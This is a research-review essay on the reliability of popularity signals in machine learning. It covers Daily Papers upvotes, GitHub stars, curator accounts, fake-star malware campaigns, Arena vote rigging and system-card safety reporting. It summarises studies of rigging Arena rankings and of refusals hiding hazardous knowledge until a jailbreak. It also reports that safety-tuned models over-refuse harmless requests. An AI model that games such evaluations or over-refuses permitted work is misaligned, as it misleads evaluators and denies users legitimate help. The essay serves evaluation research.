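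Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, describe a system that summarises every paper on the page. By April 2026 it had processed 13,388 papers over 35 months, which they put at 2% to 3% of all arXiv submissions. Five topics cover 56% of the papers: large language models, models that combine images and text, diffusion image generators, other models that handle several media, and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

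The median paper got 13 upvotes, one in ten got more than 52, and the most popular got 664. The GLM-5 technical report, with about 200, would be well inside the top tenth. The uneven distribution of upvotes doesn't validate them as a way of ranking papers, though Du and colleagues argue that it does because it gives them "genuine discriminative power". Votes would concentrate on a few papers if readers recognised the best work, but also if readers copied one another or upvoted famous names.

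Papers with unusual combinations of topics got about twice as many upvotes as papers with conventional ones. Voters seem to reward novelty, or at least titles that look novel.

Wolf and Ríos analysed the 6,524 papers that appeared on the page in 2025, which were linked to 9,154 models and 3,206 datasets. Among the 20 organisations with the most linked models and datasets, OpenMed, a medical AI project, led with 10.4%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen and a group called Unsloth with 9.7% each. Google came 20th by number of models, and Microsoft did not appear. Wolf and Ríos conclude that leadership in open research is spread widely.

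Their figures don't show who wrote the featured papers, though, and may not show whose models the papers' authors used. Hugging Face links a model to a paper when the model's description contains the paper's arXiv address. If the analysis relied on those links, an organisation could climb the ranking by publishing hundreds of small models that all mention the same paper. Microsoft's absence is therefore weak evidence of how often its research reaches the page.

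Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Daily Papers upvotes predict a paper's citations, successful replication or other later outcomes. The best available substitutes are studies of GitHub stars and a study of papers AK shared on X (formerly Twitter).

### Do GitHub stars predict citations?

Huawei researchers ran the largest test in *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026). They linked about 444,000 GitHub projects whose description page mentions arXiv to some 558,000 AI papers. They dated every star, citation and mention so they could reconstruct what an observer would have known about a paper one or ten weeks after publication.

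They then trained a neural network to forecast how many citations each paper would have exactly one year after publication. It learned from about 101,000 papers published between March 2021 and March 2023. The test used 94,525 papers published between June 2024 and June 2025, and the gap ensured that no information from the test period leaked into training. For each week of a paper's life, the researchers took the 1,000 papers with the highest forecasts and compared them with the 1,000 that turned out to be the most cited:

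precision = (papers on both lists) ÷ 1,000

A random guess would get about 11 of the 1,000 papers right. The baseline forecast used early citations and information about the authors' earlier work. Adding GitHub activity (stars, copies of the code, reported problems and proposed changes) raised precision by up to 12 percentage points, or about 120 more correct papers out of 1,000. The gain was largest one to two weeks after publication, when few papers have any citations and GitHub activity was at least as useful as the authors' track record. It shrank as citations accumulated. A different type of forecasting model produced a similar pattern.

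This is good evidence that early GitHub activity predicts citations. It doesn't show that stars identify quality, because a well-known laboratory's paper would attract both stars and citations. Guandalino and colleagues warn that citations only approximate impact, that people can fake GitHub activity, and that the method can roughly rank papers in bulk but can't accurately assess individual ones.

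They also found that GitHub projects mentioned almost all of the most cited 1% of AI papers, while 23% of AI papers were never mentioned. They suggest that absence from GitHub is itself a useful sign. But they counted mentions made at any time in a paper's first year, and a paper that becomes famous in its second month will soon appear in other people's projects and reading lists. A paper's absence after a week is therefore much weaker evidence than its absence after a year.

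Earlier studies found very different correlations between a paper's GitHub stars and its citations. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the papers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2020) found correlations of 0.70 to 0.73 for papers at five leading AI conferences. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (Alrashedy and Binjahlan, 2023) found only about 0.17 in software engineering.

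| Study | Papers | Whose stars | When the researchers counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 635 AI conference papers, 2015 to 2017 | The authors' own project | Stars and citations both in April 2019 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| Alrashedy and Binjahlan | Software engineering papers with about 300 projects | The authors' own project | Stars and citations both after publication | 0.17 |
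| Guandalino and colleagues | Papers that about 42,000 projects mentioned by November 2019 | Every project that mentions the paper | Citations a year after stars | 0.26 |
| Guandalino and colleagues | About 95,000 AI papers, June 2024 to June 2025 | Every project that mentions the paper | Stars in June 2025, citations one year after publication | 0.37 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Fan and colleagues looked at the authors' own code for peer-reviewed papers from top conferences, and compared papers from the same year. Other machine learning researchers often run that code and cite the paper when they do. Many of the software engineering projects held only data and scripts for repeating a study, which few outsiders have reason to star. Alrashedy and Binjahlan found that about a third of the software engineering projects attracted virtually no recognition.

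For each paper, Guandalino and colleagues added up the stars of every project that mentions it. If a popular program lists 50 papers on its description page, each of them is credited with all of the program's stars, which must make the totals a less precise signal.

The 0.7 correlations don't show that stars predict citations, because Fan and colleagues counted both on the same day, up to four years after publication. A paper that became famous for other reasons would have drawn readers to its code. The 0.37 correlation has a similar weakness. A paper from June 2024 had a year to gather stars before the count, so its stars and citations date from the same period, while a paper from June 2025 had only a day or so. Because of this, and because the 2019 sample was not limited to AI, the rise from 0.26 to 0.37 is weak evidence that stars have become a better guide. The forecasting test is much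 more convincing than any of the correlations because it used weekly snapshots.

Stars are also associated with how a project is presented. Fan and colleagues compared the most starred fifth of projects with the least starred 70%. The features that best distinguished the two groups were the number of links to other GitHub projects, the number of images on the description page and whether the project had a licence. Fan and colleagues don't claim that adding images earns stars, and careful authors may both do these things and do better research.

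Likes on Twitter predicted citations less well than stars did. In tweets about arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019, Guandalino and colleagues found that nine of the ten most active accounts were bots, which had posted about 58% of the tweets. After they removed the 30 most active bots, the correlation between a paper's likes and its citations a year later was −0.10, and among papers with at least one like it was 0.04. So likes barely predicted later citations, at least before 2020. A post from a single trusted account might be more informative than a paper's total likes, or have more effect.

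### Do popular accounts bring papers citations?

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in the peer-reviewed ICML paper *Position*, looked for people on X who regularly posted new arXiv papers to a large audience without mainly promoting their own work. Only AK, who curates Daily Papers, and Aran Komatsuzaki met the criteria. Between December 2018 and October 2023, the two shared over 8,000 different papers, half of them within a day of their appearance on arXiv. According to the study's slides, they shared more than 95% of the papers before those papers had any citations, so the two can't simply have been choosing papers that were already cited.

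The researchers paired each shared paper with a similar one that the account had not shared. They matched the pairs on nine characteristics:

- the year, the venue and whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
- the first author's citations and h-index, and the highest citations and h-index among all the authors
- the topic, which a language model judged from the title and abstract

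A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have written h papers with at least h citations each. Most of these characteristics had to match exactly or fall in the same band. The researchers then chose the pairs whose topics were closest.

| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared | Median citations, not shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
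| Aran Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

Weissburg and colleagues summarise this as two to three times as many citations, which slightly overstates the figure for AK. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they could arise because AK and Komatsuzaki read a great many papers and are good at picking the ones that would have done well anyway.

To check whether the curators had simply picked better papers, the researchers compared the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. Both papers had scores in 939 of 7,222 pairs, and there was no significant difference between the shared papers and their matches. This suggests that the curators had not simply picked papers that reviewers thought were better.

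Weissburg and colleagues went further and used the review scores to correct for hidden differences. They first called a paper highly cited if it was above a cut-off, such as the median, and highly scored if its review score was above a similar cut-off. They then calculated:

effect = (Y₁ − N₁) − (Y₀ − N₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the percentages of shared and unshared papers that are highly cited, and N₁ and N₀ are the corresponding percentages that are highly scored. Suppose 60% of shared papers and 41% of unshared papers are highly cited, a gap of 19 points. If 52% of shared papers and 50% of unshared papers are highly scored, the method attributes 2 of the 19 points to quality and the other 17 to sharing.

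In the real data, the gap before this correction was 19 points with the cut-off at the median, 16 at the 75th percentile and 9 at the 90th. The correction shrank the effects, but they all stayed significantly above zero. Weissburg and colleagues infer that sharing helps modest papers more than outstanding ones, but the opposite may be true in relative terms. If each cut-off divides the pooled sample, a 19-point gap at the median means that about 60% of shared papers pass it, against 41% of the others, or about one and a half times the chance. A 9-point gap at the 90th percentile means about 14.5% against 5.5%, or more than two and a half times the chance.

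### Where the matching could fail

The review-score check helps, but it covers only 13% of the pairs, and reviewers' scores are a rough measure. The correction also assumes that any hidden advantage would raise review scores and citations by the same amount, which is doubtful for the most-cited kinds of paper. A paper that comes with a free model or a convenient tool might get an ordinary review score but hundreds of citations from users. If a curator shared the paper because the model was available to download, that reason would not be reflected in the review score.

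The topics don't always match closely either. Weissburg and colleagues printed a random sample of pairs for Komatsuzaki's account. One pair matches a paper on how language models memorise their training data with a paper on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same examples. If memorisation was the more popular subject that year, the shared paper would have received more citations even if Komatsuzaki hadn't posted it.

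The study also could not match papers by institution because records were incomplete. The five authors whose work Komatsuzaki shared most often all held posts at Google, Microsoft or Meta during the period. Matching on h-index finds other established researchers, but they may not have had a large company's computers or publicity.

Some errors would instead make the accounts' influence look smaller than it was. The accounts usually posted papers before reviewers had scored them, and a reviewer who had seen the post might have given the paper a higher score. Correcting for quality would then also remove part of the accounts' influence.

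Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that only a randomised trial could settle whether the accounts' posts increase citations. They cite two such trials in other fields, which found no significant effect of tweets on citations. These trials make the result less certain but don't refute it, because machine learning researchers use X more heavily and the two accounts have far more followers than those in earlier studies. The accounts probably brought papers some extra citations, but the ratios of 1.7 and 2.6 seem to also reflect the curators' good judgement and other advantages.

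### What happens when researchers assign popularity at random

Researchers have run randomised experiments on popularity, though not with machine learning papers and human readers. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Only some participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

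In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts told people that unpopular songs were popular and popular songs were unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Early votes can also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a news site that, according to MIT News, resembles Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an upvote, a downvote or neither. An initial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25%. After an initial downvote, other users tended to correct the rating.

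The asymmetry matters for machine learning's popularity signals because Daily Papers and GitHub have upvotes and stars but no votes against. Readers who think a paper is overrated can comment but can't lower its count. Unearned early support, such as upvotes from the authors' colleagues, would therefore be harder to offset than it was on the news site. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, since rating a comment takes seconds and citing a paper usually means working on the same problem.

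The experiment closest to how people choose papers uses AI systems as the readers. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and each copy decided which to read in full. Half of the copies chose independently, in five groups of 100. The other half, also in groups of 100, saw how many earlier members of their group had picked each article.

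The copies that saw the counts picked an average of 14.3 articles, compared with 17.3 for the independent copies. Together, their groups covered 73 of the 114 articles, while the independent groups covered 90. The order of preference was nearly the same in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The counts mostly concentrated attention on articles that the model already favoured.

In a separate experiment with 20 new groups of ten model copies, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen articles a head start of five fictitious selections. Later copies picked those articles 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. Five selections is a large head start in a group of ten, and copies of one model may imitate one another more readily than people with different interests do. The articles were all economics papers from one selective journal. The result still suggests that upvotes could influence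 an AI assistant asked to choose papers from a list that displays them.

These experiments make it plausible that early popularity gives a machine learning paper more influence than its quality alone would. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody has randomised the upvotes or stars of real papers and then tracked the papers' citations.

### Company backing

Large companies' papers attract attention for reasons that have little to do with upvotes. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch et al. (2025) sorted about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders thanked in each paper.

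| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median industry-funded paper had almost twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding, and more than eight times as many as the median paper with no acknowledged funding. The researchers did not adjust for topic, year, venue or the authors' reputations, so the table doesn't show how a grant from Google would affect a given paper's citations. Company staff may also not list their employer as a funder, in which case their papers would count as unfunded and the true advantage of company backing would be larger than the table suggests.

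The abstract leads with a more striking comparison, in which 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages come from the h5-index, which is an h-index for a group's papers from five years. The industry group's index was 570, meaning that 570 of its 4,801 papers, or 12%, had at least 570 citations each. The group with public or non-profit funding had an index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893 citations to count. Because the threshold differs between groups and is higher for the group with the most papers, the medians are a fairer comparison.

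Funding type was also only weakly correlated with citations (0.133). The usual measure of explained variation is the square of the correlation, so funding accounts for under 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas give. Industry-funded papers do have a much higher typical citation count, but knowing who funded a paper does little to predict how many citations it will get.

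Some of the advantage comes from useful work. Companies build widely used tools, and the researchers give the example of PyTorch, Meta's machine learning library, whose users cite the paper that introduced it. Companies also hire well-known academics, who bring their readers with them. A famous company name may also attract attention, but the data can't separate that effect from the others. The same factors could make AK or Komatsuzaki more likely to share a paper and other researchers more likely to cite it, so the most serious gap in the study of their accounts is probably that it didn't match papers by institution.

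The share of industry-funded papers at these conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas think companies may be moving to cheaper and faster ways of publishing, and mention the GPT-4 report and Meta's report on its first LLaMA model, neither of which went through a conference. Their sample includes only conference papers, so it can't show how large the citation advantage is for the company documents that researchers now rely on most.

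## Can stars and votes be faked, and does faking them work?

Stars can guide readers to good research only if people give them sincerely, and some people don't. GitHub's rules forbid paying for stars, but sellers offer them in batches, users swap them, and some projects give gifts to anyone who stars them. Start-ups get stars in these ways to impress investors who look at star counts, some programmers do it to look better to employers, and criminals do it to make malicious software seem trustworthy.

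### Six million suspicious stars

The largest attempt to count fake stars is by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, which a leading software engineering conference published in 2026. They searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which includes 326 million stars. Their program, StarScout, looks for two patterns.

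StarScout looks for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one project and does almost nothing else on GitHub. StarScout ignores these accounts unless a project has at least 50 such stars, because sellers often won't sell fewer. The second is a group of accounts that keep starring the same projects at about the same time. The group must include at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, and each project must have received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers find it hard to avoid both patterns, because to deliver on time they must either use throwaway accounts or reuse old ones.

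StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars on 26,254 projects as suspected fakes. Some of these projects probably had no part in the faking, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He et al. therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in some month, with at least 50 that month, and over 10% of all the project's stars. The remaining 18,617 projects with suspected campaigns account for 3.8 million of the flagged stars.

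The researchers did not want to pay sellers for stars, so they tested the program on a malware campaign that others had already uncovered. It caught 81% of the campaign's 847 projects and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. They also checked what had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the projects with fake-star campaigns were gone, as were 57% of a sample of the accounts. By comparison, only 5% of ordinary projects with at least 50 stars were gone, and under 4% of the accounts that starred them.

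Neither check can prove that a particular star is fake. A real person may open an account, star one project and never come back. If a university course or a viral post sent dozens of newcomers to the same AI project in one month, StarScout could wrongly flag their stars as a campaign. Both checks also rely heavily on malware, so they are weaker evidence of StarScout's accuracy on genuine software. He et al. note that even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, it would still wrongly flag about 180 projects, so they name only projects that are obviously malicious.

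### Mostly malware, with some AI projects

The researchers could study only the names of the deleted projects, because the files are no longer available. Words such as "bot", "free" and "crack" were common, which suggests that most of the projects posed as cryptocurrency tools, game cheats or pirated software. Surviving projects with similar names contained malware, so the deleted ones probably did too.

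Of the 1,783 projects still online, He and colleagues sorted about 580 by subject, with an AI model as a second judge. Spam and malware made up 23% and AI projects 17%. Many of the AI projects were code for academic papers or products from start-ups. AI projects made up 15% of the randomly chosen part of the sample. Applying that rate to the unsorted projects gives a total of about 270 surviving AI projects with suspected campaigns, or 1.5% of the 18,617. This is an underestimate if GitHub or the owners had deleted other AI projects.

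Only 78 projects with fake-star campaigns are known to have appeared on GitHub Trending, which lists fast-rising projects. AI was the largest category, with 25. The true total is probably higher, because the archive of old Trending pages covers only five programming languages. The fake stars may not have put these projects on the page, since popular projects could have got there without them.

Criminals were still using fake stars in 2026. In June, *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) described a cryptocurrency-stealing program disguised with them. In December, *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a new malicious project was appearing every 30 seconds in a campaign that targeted gamers on GitHub and Hugging Face and used hundreds of thousands of stars to deceive them. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub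 Trending*, a guide from a small website, lists nine malicious repositories that posed as Windows versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and similar software.

AI assistants may also spread these projects. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Island into 88 malicious GitHub projects with faked stars and development histories. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best tools for one task, it recommended one of the 88, and so did Google's AI Overview. Island could not tell which signal caused the recommendations, so the stars may not have contributed.

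### Do fake stars attract real ones?

He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. They used a regression to predict how many real stars a project gained in a month from the real and fake stars it had gained earlier. Their preferred version compares each project with itself in other months, which removes the effect of lasting differences between projects, such as their subject or their authors' fame.

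| A 1% rise in | Real stars one month later | Real stars two months later | Real stars after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

By these estimates, a project that gains twice as many real stars in a month can expect about 29% more real stars the next month. Doubling its fake stars would bring only about 5% more. After two months, projects that had more fake stars tend to gain slightly fewer real ones.

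These results don't prove that fake stars cause either the short-term gain in real stars or the later loss of interest. He et al. give the example of an inexperienced, shortsighted owner who buys stars and also runs the project badly, so that real users would have lost interest anyway. The short-term gain could also have another explanation, since an owner might buy stars in the same month as a launch that attracts real ones. StarScout also counts any fakes it misses as real, so a two-month buying campaign could seem to attract genuine users. Most of the projects had too short a history for the stricter test that economists often use in such cases.

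Few of the projects gained lasting users. Only 229 of the 18,617 were linked to packages, which are software that other programmers can install and build on, and about 70% of those packages had no other published package depending on them. A few reached companies, though. Socket, a security firm whose staff took part in the study, checked about two million lists of the software its customers use and raised alerts on 283 of them.

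The regression measures only further stars. Whether fake stars on a paper's code bring it readers or citations remains untested.

### Likes and downloads on Hugging Face

In one case on Hugging Face, inflated counts do seem to have won a project attention. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that came with password-stealing malware. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The names of 657 of the accounts that liked it followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits, which is strong evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence that the downloads were fake is weaker, because HiddenLayer inferred this mainly from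 the size and speed of the count. Hugging Face removed the copy.

Most inflation of download counts seems to be unintentional. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of openly available language models, explains that automated software tests, bots and repeated downloads by the same users raise the totals, especially for small models. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers. Even so, the report found that downloads correlated strongly with all the other usage data available.

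Likes and downloads often rank models differently. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two across 66,909 Hugging Face models. Much of the difference may not come from faking, because programs download models without liking them. No study seems to have counted fake likes across Hugging Face, or fake upvotes on Daily Papers, as He and colleagues did for GitHub stars.

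### Rigged votes on Arena

Since Arena's answers are anonymous, dishonest voters first have to work out which model wrote each one. Several teams have shown that fairly simple software can often do this. Outsiders also have a financial motive to rig the votes. Mousterou, a language technology researcher, noted in January 2025 that the betting site Polymarket was taking bets on which company would top the ranking at the end of the month.

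Researchers have estimated the effect of rigging by adding dishonest votes to copies of Arena's published data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by a team from Google and four universities who worked with Arena's developers, estimates that moving a model ranked second to fifth up one place would take between 322 and 1,236 dishonest votes. An attacker would need far more battles than that to meet the right model often enough, because Arena picks the two models in each battle at random.

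An attacker can also raise a model's rank by rigging votes on other models, because Arena calculates all the ratings together. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this to raise lower-ranked models by about ten places, compared with four from rigging only the chosen model's battles. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, got larger effects with fewer votes.

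| Study | Votes in the data | Battles the attacker needs | Rise in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* | 1.7 million | 18,000 to 60,000 | One place, for a model ranked second to fifth |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | 4 to 10 places on average, for lower-ranked models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20 places |

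The 20-place rise is the largest for any model, and it required rigged votes equal to a tenth of the whole dataset. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model by 45 places when they also entered copies of other models and chose questions that suited it, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places this way. The number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking now has over 5 million votes, so an attack that took 10,000 votes in the simulation would take around 500,000 on that ranking. The coding and search rankings are much easier to manipulate because they have only about as many votes as the simulation.

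Before the 2025 studies, Arena already had bot detection, limits on each user's activity and checks for suspicious voters, and its developers were adding CAPTCHAs and logins. Min and colleagues tested other defences. Temporarily ignoring accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of rigging. Discarding votes that went strongly against the existing ratings cut the gain from the best methods only from about ten places to six or seven. Fleisig and colleagues tried a new rating formula that gives less weight to wins by weak models. It reduced the largest gain from entering copies of other models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. An attacker with enough money could also hire real people to vote, so these defences make rigging more expensive but can't rule it out.

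In January 2025 Arena knew of no attempt to rig its ranking. An anonymous bettor has claimed online to have made money by rigging it. Arena's staff replied that their defences would have filtered out the rigged votes, and no public evidence seems to settle the dispute.

### Fraud or honest attention?

A ranking can also change without any fraud. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, users had preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of GPT-4-0125-preview, which overtook another version of GPT-4 once the votes were removed. The voters may have been sincere. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the MIT and IBM researchers behind the paper advise leaderboards to screen for such outliers, though that would also discard sincere but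 surprising votes.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three well-chosen votes in a dataset of the same size also changed the leader, while random changes barely affected the ranking. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margins of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. Much of the fragility therefore comes from putting nearly equal models in a strict order.

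For machine learning research, fraud seems to be the smaller part of the problem. The 6 million suspected fake stars are under 2% of those He and colleagues examined, and most of the projects with suspected campaigns were malware, which researchers would not cite. Fake stars matter more when someone is choosing a new, little-known tool. At the July 2024 peak, about one in six projects that gained 50 or more stars had a suspected campaign. On Arena, private testing by companies has been shown to affect the live ranking, while successful rigging by outsiders remains unproven.

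Honest votes can distort a ranking as much as rigged ones. In the simulation by Fleisig and colleagues, the model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when they added only battles in Hungarian, whose winners real users had chosen. A real change in who visits the site could have a similar effect. CAPTCHAs and logins would not prevent this, but giving each language a fixed weight in the ratings would help.

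## What do company reports tell the field about safety?

Leaderboards, stars and release announcements give people much more information about how well a model performs than about the harm it could do. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected tested bias, harm or safety, not even resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads.

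That leaves system cards as the main source, and the company that writes the card also built the model, chose the tests and decided whether the results justified a release.

### A standard for reporting weapons tests

Many system cards include tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Several leading companies have promised to run such tests, and they cite the results when they judge how dangerous a model is. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that companies write system cards in the style of scientific papers but often leave out basic details of their methods. The paper proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

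| Group | What the company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question |
| Test construction and marking | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
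| Model performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts or another point of comparison did |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a company could meet every applicable criterion by fully describing a bad test.

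The criterion on safeguards matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score low on questions it could otherwise answer. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It refused 666 of them, and the scoring rules counted refusals as wrong answers. If someone later finds a jailbreak, a way around the model's refusals, the hazardous knowledge becomes available. A company that reports the low score without mentioning the safeguards makes the model look less dangerous than it may turn out to be.

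Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave these out of the public card, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the card.

### How three system cards compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged every criterion, and all three then settled the disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

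OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one biology test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three cards, so much of the missing information was of a kind that a competitor had already published.

No company met the other seven. None printed an example question, fully described how it tried to get the best performance from its model, or set out what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is probably the most serious, because a company that hasn't committed to a danger level in advance can more easily explain away a high score.

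Two of the omissions made a model look less capable of harm. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who had answered a harder version of the test.

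OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of that virology test, so a reader would have seen no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires identifying all the correct answers instead of one. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in the model's ability to solve laboratory problems. OpenAI was hardly concealing this, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out.

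Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so outsiders could not tell whether the questions required simple recall or planning. Publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed would have helped, with little risk of the whole test leaking into training data.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the cards by their own standard. The companies had published the cards before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. The researchers' figures show what careful companies left out in early 2025. Someone would need to repeat the comparison to judge the cards of late 2026.

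### Testing bias with one benchmark

Companies publish even less evidence about bias. Desai and colleagues listed benchmarks used in eleven commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three of the releases used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. It was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might choose John because it associates strength with men, or because it reasons badly.

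To find out which of these BBQ mostly detects, Desai and colleagues compared its ranking of models with the rankings from other benchmarks:

difference = (average correlation with reasoning benchmarks) − (average correlation with other bias benchmarks)

In absolute value, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning scores was 0.15 higher than its correlation with bias scores, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.23. A company could therefore improve its BBQ accuracy by making a model better at reasoning, even if the model's prejudices stayed the same. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies more often report the accuracy.

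Other safety benchmarks have similar problems. Benchmarks meant to test the same thing, such as refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, since fairness and harm each cover many different things. But the scoring method also affected the rankings, and benchmarks scored by an AI model tended to produce similar rankings whatever they were meant to test.

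Company reports that give a model's refusal rate on harmful requests should also give its rate on harmless ones, because models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too. A company that reports only the first rate shows the benefit of its safeguards but omits this drawback.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre review about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks. They discuss a finding that many safety scores rise with a model's general ability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which is called "safetywashing". The BBQ result fits this description. Later data from Desai and colleagues suggest that the problem doesn't affect all safety tests, because more capable models tended to do worse on the benchmarks for privacy and unsafe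 behaviour.

### Do influential safety benchmarks have better code?

Researchers outside the companies also use many safety benchmarks, usually with code that the benchmarks' creators published. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked how well that code works. It compared 31 benchmark papers on prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination (when a model invents facts), all from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, with 382 other papers on the same topics. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours, and the study kept the better result.

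| Result | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Had no code to run | 7 | 23% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that 61% of the benchmarks need changes before they will run, but that figure includes the seven with no code. Half of the 24 that had code ran unchanged. Even so, researchers who repair the same benchmark in different ways may run slightly different tests and publish scores that can't be compared.

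Chu and colleagues found little sign that influential benchmarks have better code. They measured influence by citations per day since publication, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the h-index of a paper's most prominent author but no significant correlation with automated measures of code quality. Papers with working code gained citations faster than papers without any accessible code, but code that needed repairs brought no significant advantage. Having an author who worked for a company made no significant difference to the citation rate either.

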